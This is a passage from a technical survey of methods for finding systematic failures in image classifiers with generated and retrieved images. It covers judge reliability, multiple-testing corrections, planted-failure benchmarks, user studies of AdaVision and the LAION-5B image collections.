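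A judge's agreement with people can also depend on how it reaches its answer. The judge in *GenOlympiad* (2026) agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions overall. On 117 questions that required evidence, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% with an added step that grounds the answer in evidence.

### Reviewing the errors by hand

Human review is the most reliable check, and a reviewer only needs to look at the errors, because an off-class image raises the error rate only if it counts as an error. In the example with an observed rate of 1.94%, 1,000 images contain about 19 errors, and removing the 14 or 15 faulty images leaves the five genuine failures. By contrast, estimating $e$ to within half a percentage point from a random sample would require reviewing about 2,200 images, far more than the 50 that people rated for LANCE.

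The reviewer should also see some correctly classified images, without being told which ones the model got wrong, because knowing that the model failed could influence the verdict. A random sample is still worth reviewing for missing attributes, since the model will have correctly classified many of the images that lack them.

### Blind spots in the filter and the generator

Using the tested model as its own filter would remove every apparent error, including genuine failures on images that match the prompt. A filter with similar weaknesses would also remove some of these genuine failures.

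Suppose a filter accepts 95% of good images and rejects 95% of off-class images. Of the 1,000 images in the example, it keeps about 936 good ones and fewer than one off-class one. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the tested model, the observed error rate falls from 1.94% to 0.58%, close to the true 0.5%. But the filter also rejects about 49 good images, and the tested model gets only about five good images wrong. If all five are among the 49, the results no longer show the failure.

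Such an overlap is likely when the tested model and the filter are both based on CLIP. Using a different type of model as the filter reduces the risk. It also helps to measure the error rate before and after filtering and, if it drops sharply, to look at the rejected images that the tested model got wrong.

Generators and judges often have the same weaknesses. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared three image generators with 11 models that answer questions about images. Both groups often failed on counting, position, orientation and the condition of objects. For these properties, the generator is more likely to draw the wrong thing and the judge is more likely to miss the error.

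If the generator can't draw something, the tested model's performance on it remains unknown. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes generators that mostly failed to draw bird feeders and glossy DVDs, even with 50 different prompts for each. Sometimes they drew the string of the bird feeder or the round hole of the disc, but not the whole object. Metzen and colleagues warn that the same could happen with marginalised groups, in which case the search would miss a classifier's poor performance on them.

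Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how common such gaps are in older generators. They tested 758 objects without added attributes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 162 of them correctly less than 80% of the time, and SDXL Turbo fell below 80% on 91. With one added attribute, Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell below 80% on 84% of the combinations tested. Judge errors may explain some of these results, because a judge that is wrong about 15% of attributes would give even a perfect generator a score not far above 80%.

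They also found that the objects and attributes Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew badly were, on average, rarer in its training data. The generator is therefore least reliable on rare slices, where the tested model is also most likely to fail. But rarity doesn't explain every failure, because the generator also drew some fairly common subjects badly, such as badminton.

### How faithful recent generators are

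Hayes et al. and Basappa et al. each had people grade the images. The table gives the share of images that showed the requested property, although the two sets of categories match only roughly.

| Property | Flux (Hayes) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (Hayes) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (Basappa) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Basappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 93% | 97% | 79% | 96% |
| Position | 50% | 23% | 44% | 91% |
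| Viewpoint | 33% | 23% | 78% | 100% |
| Number of objects | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Average of all categories | 51% | 40% | 61% | 90% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 40% in one study and 61% in the other, so the prompts matter a lot. Hayes and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke errors, and an image of a fly on a flower is much easier to generate. The differences between properties are more useful than these averages for planning a search. Colour is fairly safe to vary, but counts need checking even with the best generator in the table. The 100% for viewpoint is based on only 18 images.

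Generators also have difficulty leaving things out. Basappa and colleagues found that all three of their generators often failed to do so, especially when the prompt contained "no" or "without". *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) found that openly available generators did much worse on scenes that contradict ordinary experience, while commercial ones were less affected.

Image generators now draw plain objects much more reliably than added details. In a repeated test by Basappa and colleagues, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 drew all 60 general scenes correctly but included the requested detail in only 53 of 60 other images. A generator with an off-class rate of almost 5% could still get a perfect score on 60 images, and that rate is ten times the true failure rate in the example above.

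## Counting false discoveries and missed failures

Even if every generated image shows exactly what its prompt asked for, some slices will look like failures by luck. Suppose a search tests 1,230 slices with 16 images each, as Metzen and colleagues did for minivans, and the tested model has an error rate of 5% on all of them. There is then no systematic failure to find. The probability of four or more errors in a given slice is

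$$P(X\ge 4)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{16}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{16-k}\approx 0.007$$

so about nine slices will have that many (1,230 × 0.007 = 8.6). Each has an observed error rate of at least 25%, five times the true rate. Each also has a readable description, and it usually isn't hard to think of a reason why purple minivans in fog might confuse a classifier.

### Corrections for many tests

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, which here means a true error rate of 5%. For each number of errors, the table gives the p-value, the number of slices that reach that number by luck, and the chance that a slice with a true error rate of 25% reaches it.

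| Errors in 16 images | p-value | Slices expected by luck | Chance for a 25% slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.043 | 53 | 80% |
| 4 or more | 0.0070 | 8.6 | 60% |
| 5 or more | 0.00086 | 1.1 | 37% |
| 6 or more | 0.000081 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 7 or more | 0.000006 | 0.007 | 8% |

The customary threshold of 0.05 is meant for a single test. Here it would let through 53 slices. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,230 ≈ 0.00004 and keeps the probability of any false discovery below 5%. A slice then needs seven errors to pass. A slice on which the model errs five times as often as usual reaches seven only 8% of the time, so the correction removes most of the real discoveries along with nearly all the false ones.

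*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Here $\alpha$ is the threshold for a single test and $m$ is the number of tests. The method helps when there are few tests, as in Sarkar's use of it for five factors, where the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. With 1,230 slices it changes almost nothing, because six errors in a slice would be significant only after more than 600 other slices had been found significant.

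In Sarkar's results, all five factors remained significant after correction, including vertical position, where Sarkar had planted no fault and the $F$ was only 1.5. With 5,000 images, even a trivial effect can remain significant after any such correction, so the size of the effect has to be judged separately.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* allows some false discoveries but limits their expected share among everything reported, the *false discovery rate*. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag groups of people for whom a model does worse. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

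$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and reports the first $k$ groups. Suppose that 30 of the 1,230 slices really have an error rate of 25% and the other 1,200 have 5%. In a typical search, about 12 slices then have five or more errors. With $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold for the twelfth is 12 × 0.1/1,230 ≈ 0.00098, just above the p-value for five errors, so the procedure reports all 12. About one of them is false. Bonferroni would have reported two or three slices.

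The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain forms of positive dependence. Slices from a design domain often overlap, so their tests may not meet this condition. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version holds under any dependence, but it divides the threshold by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is about 7.7 here. With this version, a slice in the example would usually need seven errors again to be flagged.

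The real situation is worse than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, a search has to estimate the baseline failure rate, so it should use far more images for the baseline than for any single slice. Second, the number of tests is often larger than it looks. Testing five classifiers on the same 1,230 slices takes 6,150 tests, and looking for several wrong labels multiplies that number again.

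### Retesting the worst slices

The slice with the highest observed error rate among many is probably difficult, but chance probably raised its rate too. If all 1,230 slices have a true error rate of 5%, the worst one will show at least five errors, or 31%, in about two out of three searches. The search also overestimates the error rates of real failures. Slices with a true error rate of 25% that show at least four errors have an average observed rate of 32%. The rate measured during the search is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model fails on a slice selected this way.

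The remedy is to make new images for the most suspicious slices and count only the errors on the new images. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a two-class classifier does unusually badly, does the equivalent with a fixed dataset. It searches one part of the data and tests the groups it finds on the other. This also means that the correction for multiple tests only has to cover those groups. A generator makes this easier because there is no need to hold images back.

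Here is what four plans would achieve in the example with 30 real failures:

| Plan | Images | Real failures found | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 per slice, Bonferroni | 19,700 | 2 | under 0.1 |
| 16 per slice, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 19,700 | 11 | 1 |
| 60 per slice, Bonferroni | 73,800 | 26 | under 0.1 |
| 16 per slice, then 100 new images for every slice with three or more errors | 27,200 | 24 | under 0.1 |

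The last plan retests about 76 slices, two thirds of which passed the first round by chance. The first round can be this lenient because retesting with 100 images distinguishes a 5% failure rate from a 25% one almost perfectly, even with a Bonferroni correction for 76 tests.

Metzen and colleagues in effect did this for their orange minivans. They found 300 errors in 1,000 new images, and that 30% error rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so luck can't explain it. They also found that 16 images per slice are nearly enough, but they tested this by ranking 100 slices that included a strong planted failure. The result supports using 16 images per slice in the first round, not treating 16 images as proof of a failure.

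Weaker failures take more images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates $p_1$ and $p_0$ in one planned comparison at the 5% level, we need roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

images from each prompt. For 25% against 5% this is 46. For the flies of Wiles and colleagues, with 4.11% on flowers against 0.48% in general, it is about 260.

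Retesting only removes luck. Off-class images and confounding shifts will turn up in the new images as well.

### Searches run by language models

An agent that thinks up hypotheses as it goes has no fixed list of tests to correct for, and it can keep retesting the same hypothesis until the result comes out positive. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how often such searches report behaviours the model doesn't have. They studied language models and image generators rather than classifiers. In one task, a language model had to find out when an image generator draws cats of one colour disproportionately often. In another, it looked for prompts that produce too many right-handed people.

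They retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. Five existing search methods had average false discovery rates between 51% and 67% on the image tasks. All five relied on the language model to judge whether it had enough evidence, rather than on a statistical test.

Madras and colleagues then gave half of each search's budget to a fresh test of its finds. They used *e-values*, which suit a search that makes up its mind along the way. An e-value is a number that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. One way to obtain it from a p-value is

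$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

with $\kappa$ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. If $\kappa=\tfrac12$, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. The usual comparison is with a gambler who stakes one dollar against the claim that there is no effect. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to come out ahead, however many rounds they play and whenever they choose to stop. The searcher can therefore multiply the e-values from successive batches of new images, so two batches with a p-value of 0.01 each give 25.

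To report finds from $K$ hypotheses, the matching version of Benjamini–Hochberg takes the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value satisfies

$$k\,E_{(k)}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}$$

With 20 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, the right side is 200. Four hypotheses with an e-value of 50 each pass together, while a single hypothesis would need an e-value of 200 to pass alone. Overlap between the hypotheses doesn't affect the guarantee.

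With this filter, the average false discovery rate on the image tasks fell to between 7% and 19%. The limit was 10%, and Madras and colleagues suspect that the excess comes from hypotheses worded too loosely to check properly. Across all tasks, including text, the filter also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% for the same number of queries.

Their own method, DISCO, recovers much of this. It tests hypotheses in batches, drops those that start badly, and corrects for the number it actually tested instead of a maximum fixed beforehand. In its stricter form, the language model that picks the next hypothesis is given only a rough measure of how strong the evidence is, never the outputs. On the image tasks, DISCO averaged 6.9 true discoveries per run with about 1% false ones, compared with 2.7 true discoveries for the best filtered search. On an unusual task about mirror symmetry,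 however, it found only about one per run, fewer than some of the unfiltered searches.

These calculations don't depend on the kind of model being tested, so the method should work for image classifiers. The 51% to 67% range may not hold for classifiers, but agents that search for classifier failures also use a language model to judge a few images, and I know of no reason to expect them to be much more reliable.

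### Planting failures to find

Retesting reported failures shows which ones are false discoveries, but it doesn't reveal the failures that the search missed. To count missed failures, researchers plant failures in a model and check which ones a method finds.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built the largest such benchmark to evaluate Domino, their method for clustering errors. It has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which the model does badly. They planted three kinds of weakness, chosen after a survey of failures that others had reported:

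- **Rare slices.** One subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlations.** The label usually occurs together with something else, as birds do with sky.
- **Noisy labels.** Between 1% and 30% of the labels in one subclass are wrong.

Training on such data doesn't always produce the intended weakness, so they kept a model only if its accuracy on the slice was at least 10 points lower. A trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit. They therefore added simulated models, whose predictions are random draws with extra errors only in the planted slice.

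Domino found 36% of the 1,235 slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. These figures include some settings that use recordings of brain activity instead of images. On the planted correlations, a very simple method did better than Domino. It sorts the images by true label and predicted label, which probably works because a planted correlation produces one dominant type of error.

The benchmark's score is *precision-at-10*, the share of the ten most typical images in a reported group that belong to the planted slice. Only the best-matching group counts, so a method can report any number of meaningless groups without lowering its score. According to *GH-ESD*, most work reports precision because recall is hard to define. A method may split one planted slice into two groups or merge two slices into one group, and recall then depends on the rules for matching groups to slices.

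Metzen and colleagues deliberately made their CLIP-based classifiers mistake certain cars for trucks, without training anything. To make a classifier fail on red vans in forests, they compared each image with "car", "truck" and three more texts, one each for the colour, the background and the type of car. The lowest of the three extra similarities became the score of a hidden third class, and the classifier predicted "truck" if "truck" and the hidden class together got more than half the probability.

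Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 to "car" and 0.22 to "truck". If its lowest similarity to the three extra texts is 0.26, the hidden class gets 72% of the probability and the classifier outputs "truck". If one of the three fits poorly and the lowest similarity is 0.23, "car" gets 84%. The classifier therefore fails mainly on images that match all three texts. Planting a failure this way takes almost no effort, but it makes the search easy in one respect, because the failure is worded in terms of the same attributes that the search varies, so some prompt always describes it exactly.

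### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

Neither benchmark penalises false discoveries, because recognising one requires knowing every real failure. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) comes close to meeting this condition by using very simple drawn images. A network learns to say whether an image contains a square. For certain combinations of features, such as a square together with a blue circle, all the training labels are wrong. The trained network is almost always wrong on those combinations and 99% accurate elsewhere, so it can have few failures besides the planted ones.

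Let $T$ be the set of images in a true failure and $R$ a group that a method reports. The group belongs to the failure if

$$\frac{|R\cap T|}{|R|}\ge 0.8$$

A failure counts as discovered if the reported groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. For example, a method that reports "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" has discovered a failure on zebras. The *discovery rate* is the share of true failures discovered, and the false discovery rate is the share of reported groups that belong to no true failure.

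(The abbreviation FDR needs care. Jain and colleagues, in their 2026 work on models that answer questions, use it for "failure discovery rate", the share of valid questions that the tested model gets wrong. There a high value means a successful search.)

Plumb and colleagues compared four methods that group images, including their own, PlaneSpot, which first reduces each image to a point in a plane. They then repeated the test with photographs from COCO and a more lenient threshold of 50%. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), Yu, Zou and colleagues later ran three of the methods on Domino's benchmark. The last column gives their results for rare slices.

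| Method | Discovery rate, drawn images | False discovery rate, drawn images | Discovery rate, photographs | Precision-at-10, Domino's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 18% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 53% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | not tested |

The false discovery rates make the methods look better than they are, because Plumb and colleagues left out the cases in which a method discovered nothing and counted only the top-ranked groups in the others. They couldn't calculate the rate for photographs, because the networks in those experiments also have natural failures that nobody has listed.

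Every method found a smaller share of the failures when a network had three instead of one, often because it merged several into one group. Most methods also did worse on failures that depended on more features. Both results suggest that rare combinations of features will be hard to find in an ordinary network, which may well have dozens of weaknesses.

PlaneSpot is first in three columns and last in the fourth. It was also last on the benchmark's correlations and noisy labels. The results differ again in a newer comparison in *CB-SLICE*, where Spotlight scores close to zero on three of four datasets for an ordinary network. That comparison also shows that precision-at-10 can be much higher than precision over a whole group. On Waterbirds, 53% of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching groups came from the planted slices, but only 5% of all the images in those groups did. Ordinary clustering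 that ignores errors did just as well on the second measure. The comparison may have put Domino at a disadvantage, because it chose the number of groups by a general rule and allowed at most 20, while Domino's developers used 25.

In each of these four papers, the paper's own method did best overall. The tests may still have been fair, but this is a good reason not to choose a method from a single table.

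### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A group of images becomes a finding only when someone says what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any failures in it. They took 20 groups of images from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot and, for comparison, 20 random selections of misclassified images.

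Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of images, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 images and described where they thought the network underperformed. This gave 180 hypotheses, three per group. To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find photographs that might fit it, then confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the class.

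By this measure, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. So the tools can help, but even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. Plumb and colleagues had already explained how this can happen. Suppose a network recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that looks for errors may group the other 10% together, and anyone who sees that group will wrongly conclude that the network can't recognise zebras with people.

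The students also disagreed with one another. For 75% of the tools' groups, at least one of the three gave a different description from the others, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. A team that shows a group to only one person is therefore recording one of several possible hypotheses.

I would treat the percentages as rough estimates. With 15 photographs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 12 points, so chance alone can move a hypothesis across the 20-point line.

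The photographs also came from the same pool as the groups, so some of the errors that suggested a hypothesis may have counted as evidence for it. The 44 hypotheses without enough photographs concerned rare kinds of image, where a generator would be most useful.

### Planted and natural failures

Planted failures differ from natural ones in ways that probably make them easier to find. On Plumb and colleagues' drawn images, networks are wrong almost every time within a planted failure, whereas the orange minivans misled a classifier 30% of the time. Eyuboglu and colleagues' trained models had to lose at least 10 points. Planted failures also come from a dataset's own annotations, so they can always be described briefly. A benchmark built from them can't measure how often a method misses failures that are hard to put into words, and Yu and colleagues object that it overlooks any pattern the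 annotations don't record.

How researchers plant failures can also change the conclusion. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors gave a precision 9 points higher than those of a network trained on images alone when the models were simulated, but the advantage disappeared with trained models. The simulated errors outside the planted slice were scattered at random, which is rarely true of real errors.

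Plumb and colleagues tried to plant failures by mislabelling training photographs of, say, elephants with people, but the network sometimes learned to recognise them anyway. It learned all the intended failures in only 65 of 90 cases, and the more specific ones least often. They dropped the other 25 cases, so their results for photographs over-represent broad failures. They leave open whether failures caused by wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally.

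It isn't even clear how to count natural failures. Chen and colleagues reported about 500 error slices for CLIP, but they point out that these aren't 500 separate faults. When they repaired a model on one slice, the model also improved on other slices that shared an attribute with the repaired one. So "white cats", "sitting cats" and "white sitting cats" may be three reports of the same weakness.

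### What a search without finds rules out

If the tested model makes no errors on 16 images of a slice, its true error rate there could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 images without an error. Testing all 1,230 minivan slices this way would take about 368,000 images and leave 17,490 of the 18,720 descriptions in the design domain untested.

Testing more images can't show whether a model fails on descriptions outside the list or on scenes the generator can't draw. Madras and colleagues note that a test's sensitivity, the share of real effects it detects, has no clear meaning in an open-ended search, because nobody can list the real effects. They instead compare methods by the number of true discoveries each makes for a given budget. This shows which method finds more failures, but not how many both miss. A failure is established once it recurs on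 new images, but ruling out other failures would require testing every description that nobody has tried. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep running ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled data alongside their tool.

A developer can check the search by planting some failures in a copy of the model and running the same search on it. If the search misses most of them, finding no failures in the original model is only weak evidence that it has none. A search that recovers all of 20 planted failures could still miss up to 14% of failures of that kind, and natural failures may be harder to find.

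## Searching large collections of real photographs

A generator could make images for the hypotheses that Johnson and colleagues couldn't check in COCO, but a larger collection may already contain suitable photographs. Web collections hold billions of images, and CLIP can search them with a sentence. Real photographs don't have the flaws of generated images, but a person or another model still has to confirm what each photograph shows.

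### How AdaVision works

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision for this kind of search. Its pool was LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images with their captions. To test an object detector on stop signs, for example, the user and the tool take these steps:

1. The user types the topic, "stop sign". CLIP converts it to a vector $q_t$, and AdaVision fetches the images with the closest vectors.
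2. The tested model processes these images, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. Off-topic images don't show a stop sign or are unrealistic for the application.
3. AdaVision picks up to three of the on-topic images, preferring failures, and averages their vectors with random weights to get $q_i$. It then searches again with a vector between $q_i$ and $q_t$.
4. Two small classifiers, trained on the user's marks in less than a second, sort the new images so that likely failures come first and likely off-topic images last. The user marks more images, and the search returns to step 3.

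The new search vector in step 3 is

$$q=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,q_i+\frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,q_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The lower $\lambda$ is, the more the search favours images that resemble the failures over images that fit the words. If the first failures include signs partly covered by snow, the next round will probably return more of them, and the user can narrow the topic to "stop sign in snow". Users found that Google's commercial detector missed such signs.

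GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, suggests further topics. It first answers requests such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign". AdaVision then combines these answers with earlier topics that had high failure rates, and GPT-3 uses them to propose similar topics. The user chooses which suggestions to try, so only a few need to be good.

### The user study

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. Each completed two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a plain search by topic name. The topics differed between rounds, and the order was random.

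| Task | Tested model | Users | Subjects | Advantage of the full tool, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ViT-H/14 | 16 | Bananas, brooms | 0.59 |
| Object detection | Google Cloud Vision | 16 | Bicycles, stop signs | 0.88 |
| Captioning | OFA-Huge | 8 | Kitchens, elementary schools | 0.97 |

Users found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two failure-prone topics with it, but only one did so with the plain search. Users also rated the work easier with the full tool (3.05 against 4.10 on a five-point difficulty scale).

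The plain search lacked the topic suggestions, the automatic sorting and the adaptive retrieval, so the user study can't separate their effects. A smaller experiment on 12 broad topics tested the adaptive retrieval alone. Among 100 images per topic, it found more failures than retrieval by topic name did, mainly because it found others quickly once it had a few. One of the researchers labelled all these images, which may have introduced some bias.

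A topic counted as failure-prone once a user had collected eight or ten failures in it, regardless of how many images the model got right. If a detector misses 5% of all stop signs, any topic about stop signs will yield ten failures in about 200 images. So the study measured how fast people found errors, but not whether those errors were systematic. Testing that requires comparing the failure rate on images nobody selected for difficulty with a baseline.

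### Failure rates on new images

Gao and colleagues measured such rates for 30 AdaVision topics, five for each of six ImageNet classes. They searched LAION-5B using only each topic's name and labelled the first 50 images that fitted the topic, leaving out any the users had already seen. They did the same for Domino's descriptions.

| Source of the images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain query, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
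| ImageNet validation photographs | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino, descriptions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, descriptions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues report that AdaVision's failure rates are two to three times Domino's, though the ratios in the table range from 2.2 to 3.9. The users searched only for failures of ViT-H/14, but the ResNet-50 shares many of the same weaknesses.

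Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baseline, but that depends on which baseline is used. Domino's rates for ViT-H/14 are below the ImageNet rate but about six times the plain-query rate. The plain query is the better comparison because it uses the same collection and the same definition of an error. ImageNet accepts only one label per photograph, while they accepted a label for any object in the picture. Domino therefore also found descriptions on which ViT-H/14 failed unusually often, though less often than on AdaVision's topics.

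AdaVision's users also had more freedom than Domino. Their topics included "toy banana", "lemon clipart" and people flying on brooms, whereas Domino could only group ImageNet's validation images. Failures on clip art don't matter much to a developer whose classifier will only receive photographs. However, the table favours Domino by omitting descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the class. These were 62% of the template descriptions and 33% of those from the captioning model.

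The failures also occurred outside LAION-5B. On the same 30 topics, ViT-H/14 failed on 27% of a set of LAION images and 23% of images from Google's image search. Further training on 600 images from the topics raised its accuracy on new LAION images of those topics from 73% to 91%. Training on 600 images from plain queries instead raised it to 83%, so about half of the improvement didn't require knowing the topics.

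### Retrieved and generated images compared

Vendrow and colleagues used crowd workers to compare retrieved images with generated ones. The workers saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given ImageNet class or a given change, such as snow, night or the colour blue. The images came from Bing, from a CLIP search of LAION-5B, or from a text-to-image generator that used class "words" Vendrow and colleagues had learned by textual inversion.

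The generated images showed both the object and the change more often than Bing's did. The LAION images showed the change nearly as often as the generated ones but more often lacked the object. When Vendrow and colleagues searched for plates in unusual settings, the retrieved pictures often lacked either the plate or the setting. But the searches identified each class only by name, whereas the generator had learned it from ImageNet photographs, which may explain some of the generator's advantage.

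Real photographs can also contain confounding shifts. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, almost all the plates were empty, as in Stable Diffusion's images. A photograph of a stop sign in snow may also have dim light and low contrast, and a collection is unlikely to contain the same sign on a clear day. An image editor can try to remove the snow and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

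Retrieval also fails if nobody has photographed the scene. Gao and colleagues found no image for "a large banana sitting in the middle of an abandoned building", even in LAION-5B. They add that CLIP searches get worse as descriptions become more complex, especially those with several relations between objects. Combinations of five attributes, like those in Metzen and colleagues' minivan domain, are therefore difficult to search for, because matching photographs are scarce and CLIP is less likely to find those that exist.

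Searching for photographs is usually much faster than generating images because the image vectors already exist, but manual checking becomes the bottleneck in a large retrieval test. With 50 photographs for each of 1,230 minivan slices, someone would have to check up to 61,500 images. Reviewing only the apparent errors reduces the work, as it does for generated images.

### Photographs that the search leaves out

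A CLIP search returns the images that CLIP ranks as the closest matches to the query. In a collection of billions, the first 50 for "a photo of a banana" are likely to be unusually clear examples, which may partly explain why ViT-H/14 failed on only 1.3% of the retrieved images. The search will rarely return a picture of a banana that CLIP doesn't recognise, even though a tested model based on CLIP would probably fail on that picture too. Adding the vectors of known failures to the query broadens the search, but the first failures still have to come from images that CLIP ranked highly.

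This problem is worse for specialised subjects. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for biomedical and satellite images and that CLIP probably represents them less well. Alblas and colleagues raise the same concern about military vehicles, which are underrepresented in the training data of such models.

The tested model may also have been trained on the retrieved photographs. OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP, was trained on LAION's collections, so testing it on LAION images partly tests it on its own training data. Models usually do better on images they were trained on, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Alblas and colleagues note that the models they used may have been trained on the public images in their study. They could rule this out only for unpublished recordings made for their own project. The problem is smaller for a ResNet-50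 trained only on ImageNet, although the same photograph can appear in both ImageNet and LAION.

### LAION-5B and its successors

LAION-5B is no longer available in the form that AdaVision used. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that it contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the collection, withdrew it immediately. In August 2024, LAION published a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, described in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024). It has 5.5 billion links with captions and omits 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected abuse material. One of its two versions also excludes most other sexual content. To get access, researchers must state their affiliation and accept conditions.

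The new version adds no images, so it includes nothing from after September 2022. Like its predecessor, it supplies links rather than pictures. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that a website's owner can remove a picture or put a different one at the same address. In 2023, LAION computed a digital fingerprint of each original image, which makes replacements detectable but can't bring back lost images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later.

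Lost images matter more if they differ from the rest. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined this in DataComp, another large collection of links. Images that no longer downloaded were larger on average and showed more faces than those that did, but the differences were slight. Dead links may therefore shrink a collection without distorting it much. Many working links lead to images too small to use. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a newer crawl of 372 million DataComp links, in which small size was the main reason for rejecting downloaded images.

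A text search also needs an index of the image vectors. In January 2023, LAION published one for LAION-5B that people could use online or download (*CLIP-Retrieval Update*). *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) used Re-LAION-5B, which is searchable in the same way, to find photographs in which models that answer questions about images report absent objects. It removed near-duplicates because, by one estimate, up to 30% of LAION's images are duplicates, and one difficult photograph could otherwise count as many failures.

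Smaller collections, such as *Public Domain 12M*, avoid dead links by storing the images themselves. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection of 103.8 million images, with their CLIP vectors and a ready-made index. Each image also comes with an object detector's results and a classifier's probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A tester can therefore search for minivans without relying on CLIP, although the classifier will have systematic errors of its own.

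MONET was designed for training image generators, which limits its use for testing. About 13.8 million of its images are generated, so testers have to exclude them. Aubin and colleagues also discarded pictures with low scores for visual appeal from its two largest sources. This probably removed many dark, blurred or cluttered photographs, on which classifiers are especially likely to fail. MONET is also less than a fiftieth the size of Re-LAION-5B. If a rare combination occurs in 50 of Re-LAION-5B's images, a random sample of them as large as MONET would contain about one.

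### Searching a developer's own photographs

Some newer tools search the developer's own photographs, which may be closer than web pictures to the images the model will receive in use. In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues also tag a pool of further photographs with their attributes and select those that match the worst slices. They use these for further training, but a developer could also label them and use them as a fresh test.

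*GH-ESD* searches for individual objects instead of whole images. How well an object fits a hypothesis, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", depends on the vision-language model's raw scores $z$ for the answers "yes" and "no":

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as $c$ rises. The method sorts the objects with $c>0.5$ by score and moves a window along the list. It fits a line to the errors in each window and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This avoids deciding exactly which objects belong to the slice.

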